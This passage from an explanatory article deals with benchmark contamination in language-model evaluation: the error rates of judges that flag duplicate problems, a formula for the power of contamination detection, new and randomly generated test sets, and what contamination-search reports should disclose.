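The judgment step makes mistakes too. Spiesberger and colleagues labelled 190 pairs by hand and compared their labels with those of their judge, a small Gemini model. The judge recognised at least 96% of the pairs they had labelled equivalent or exact, but it missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs in which one task was only part of the other. It also accepted up to 5.5% of the pairs that weren't duplicates.

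The team checked 100 candidates per problem in each dataset. At an error rate of 5.5%, the judge would wrongly flag at least one of them 99.7% of the time if none were real copies and the errors were independent. The team therefore had a stronger model recheck the flagged pairs. For math problems, the judge would also need a rule about problems that differ only in their numbers, since people disagree on whether those count as leaks.

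Tests of the model itself, such as partial-prompt completion, can find leaks without access to the training data, but they can also be too weak. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give a formula for the smallest share of leaked items that such a test can detect 80% of the time, with a 5% false-alarm rate:

$$\alpha_{\min} \approx \frac{2.486}{e\sqrt{m}}$$

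Here m is the number of items tested, and e is the difference between the average scores of seen and unseen items, divided by the standard deviation for unseen items. If e is 0.5 (an invented value), a test on 500 problems can detect a leak of about 22% of them. On the 30 problems of an AIME, at least 91% would have to leak for the test to detect it. The formula assumes that the scores of unseen items are already known accurately, and in the paper's experiments it gave unreliable sample sizes for small tests, so these figures are only a rough guide.

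Shihab and colleagues also trained a small model on leaked items from SQuAD, the reading-comprehension benchmark. Verbatim copies left a stronger signal than paraphrases, so testing the model cannot fully replace a search that can find reworded copies.

### New and randomly generated problems

A developer can avoid much of the difficulty by testing on problems written after the model's training data was complete, but new problems arrive slowly. ArxivMath, one of the benchmarks in the *ResearchMath-14K* check, had 143 problems across five monthly sets of 17 to 41 each. If a model solves 70% of the problems, the 95% margin of error is about 16 percentage points with 30 problems, 7.5 with 143 and 4 with 500. A small new benchmark can reveal a large drop from an inflated score, but it can't reliably separate two similar models.

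New problems also don't stay new, because later models train on more recent text. Zhang and colleagues note that regularly adding new problems costs money and makes scores hard to compare over time. A private test set lasts longer, but outsiders have to trust the organisation that holds it. Even a new contest problem may resemble an older one, as the MathArena developers warn.

A program can easily generate an almost unlimited number of problems by filling a template with random numbers and calculating the answers, so the developer can create a new test for every model. A single template with three numbers and 50 possible values for each gives 125,000 versions. Wu and colleagues, for example, randomly generated arithmetic expressions for their Qwen experiments.

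Such a test covers only what a program can generate and solve. It might be a good measure of arithmetic and simple word problems but a poor one of competition geometry or proofs. Random numbers prevent a model from memorising the answer, but it can still learn the template, so a high score doesn't show that it can solve unfamiliar kinds of problems. *MixtureVitae* raises this concern about a generated problem in which two people have certain ages and numbers of pencils. It suggests that a model might cope with new numbers but fail if the problem involved three people, and it leaves this for future work.

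### What should a developer report?

The report of a contamination search has to include the search's settings, because the result depends on them. *Orca-Math* (Mitra, Khanpour and colleagues, 2024) compared the GSM8K test questions with its 200,000 training problems, most of which a language model had written. It measured the overlap of each pair as the number of shared n-grams divided by the number of distinct n-grams in the two texts combined. Eight test questions had an overlap above 0.5 when the n-grams were single words, but none did when they were runs of two or more words.

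Someone who reported only the result for two-word runs could truthfully say there were no matches. Even the single-word search would miss the two MATH problems about three-digit multiples of 11 from an earlier section, because their overlap is at most 0.4 once common words are removed.

The table compares what three reports disclose.

| | *K2-Horizon* | *ResearchMath-14K* | Mitra and colleagues |
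|---|---|---|---|
| Window | 8 tokens for questions | 14 and 18 words | 1 word, also 2 or more |
| Normalisation | That of the Olmo 3 tool | Lowercase letters and digits | Lowercase, no punctuation or common words |
| Parts matched | Question, answer and passage | Problem statement | Question |
| Recall on planted verbatim copies | Not given | 71 of 71 | Not given |
| Recall on planted reworded copies | Not given | Not given | Not given |

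A report should also say which stages of training the search covered, how many distinct problems it flagged and how many were too short to check. A few sample matches would help readers judge the search's precision. When Zhang and colleagues compared MATH with the Pile, one match contained a long alternating sum from a test question, while another was only the phrase "where B is the area of the base and h is the height". They also tried to establish a common procedure for measuring overlap, but only a few developers were interested and it wasn't widely adopted.

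The last row of the table is the most important gap, and filling it takes some work. Shihab and colleagues tried to paraphrase 200 benchmark items for their experiment, but only 138 passed their checks, which required the answer to stay the same and limited the overlap with the original wording. That limit on overlap is unsuitable for measuring recall, because it would remove the paraphrases that an exact-match search is most likely to find. The planted copies should resemble the ones that people and models produce, including translations and changes of notation. A sample of 100 is enough for a useful estimate. If the search finds five of them, its recall for that kind of copy is probably between 2% and 11%.

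Even with separate recall figures for verbatim and reworded copies, a reader can't calculate how many problems leaked. In the first version of the 500-problem example, the search correctly flagged 59 problems. A reader who assumed all leaks were verbatim would divide 59 by 0.95 and estimate 62 contaminated problems, when there were 100. To correct the estimate, the developer needs to know the proportion of verbatim to reworded copies, which requires searching at least part of the training data by meaning.
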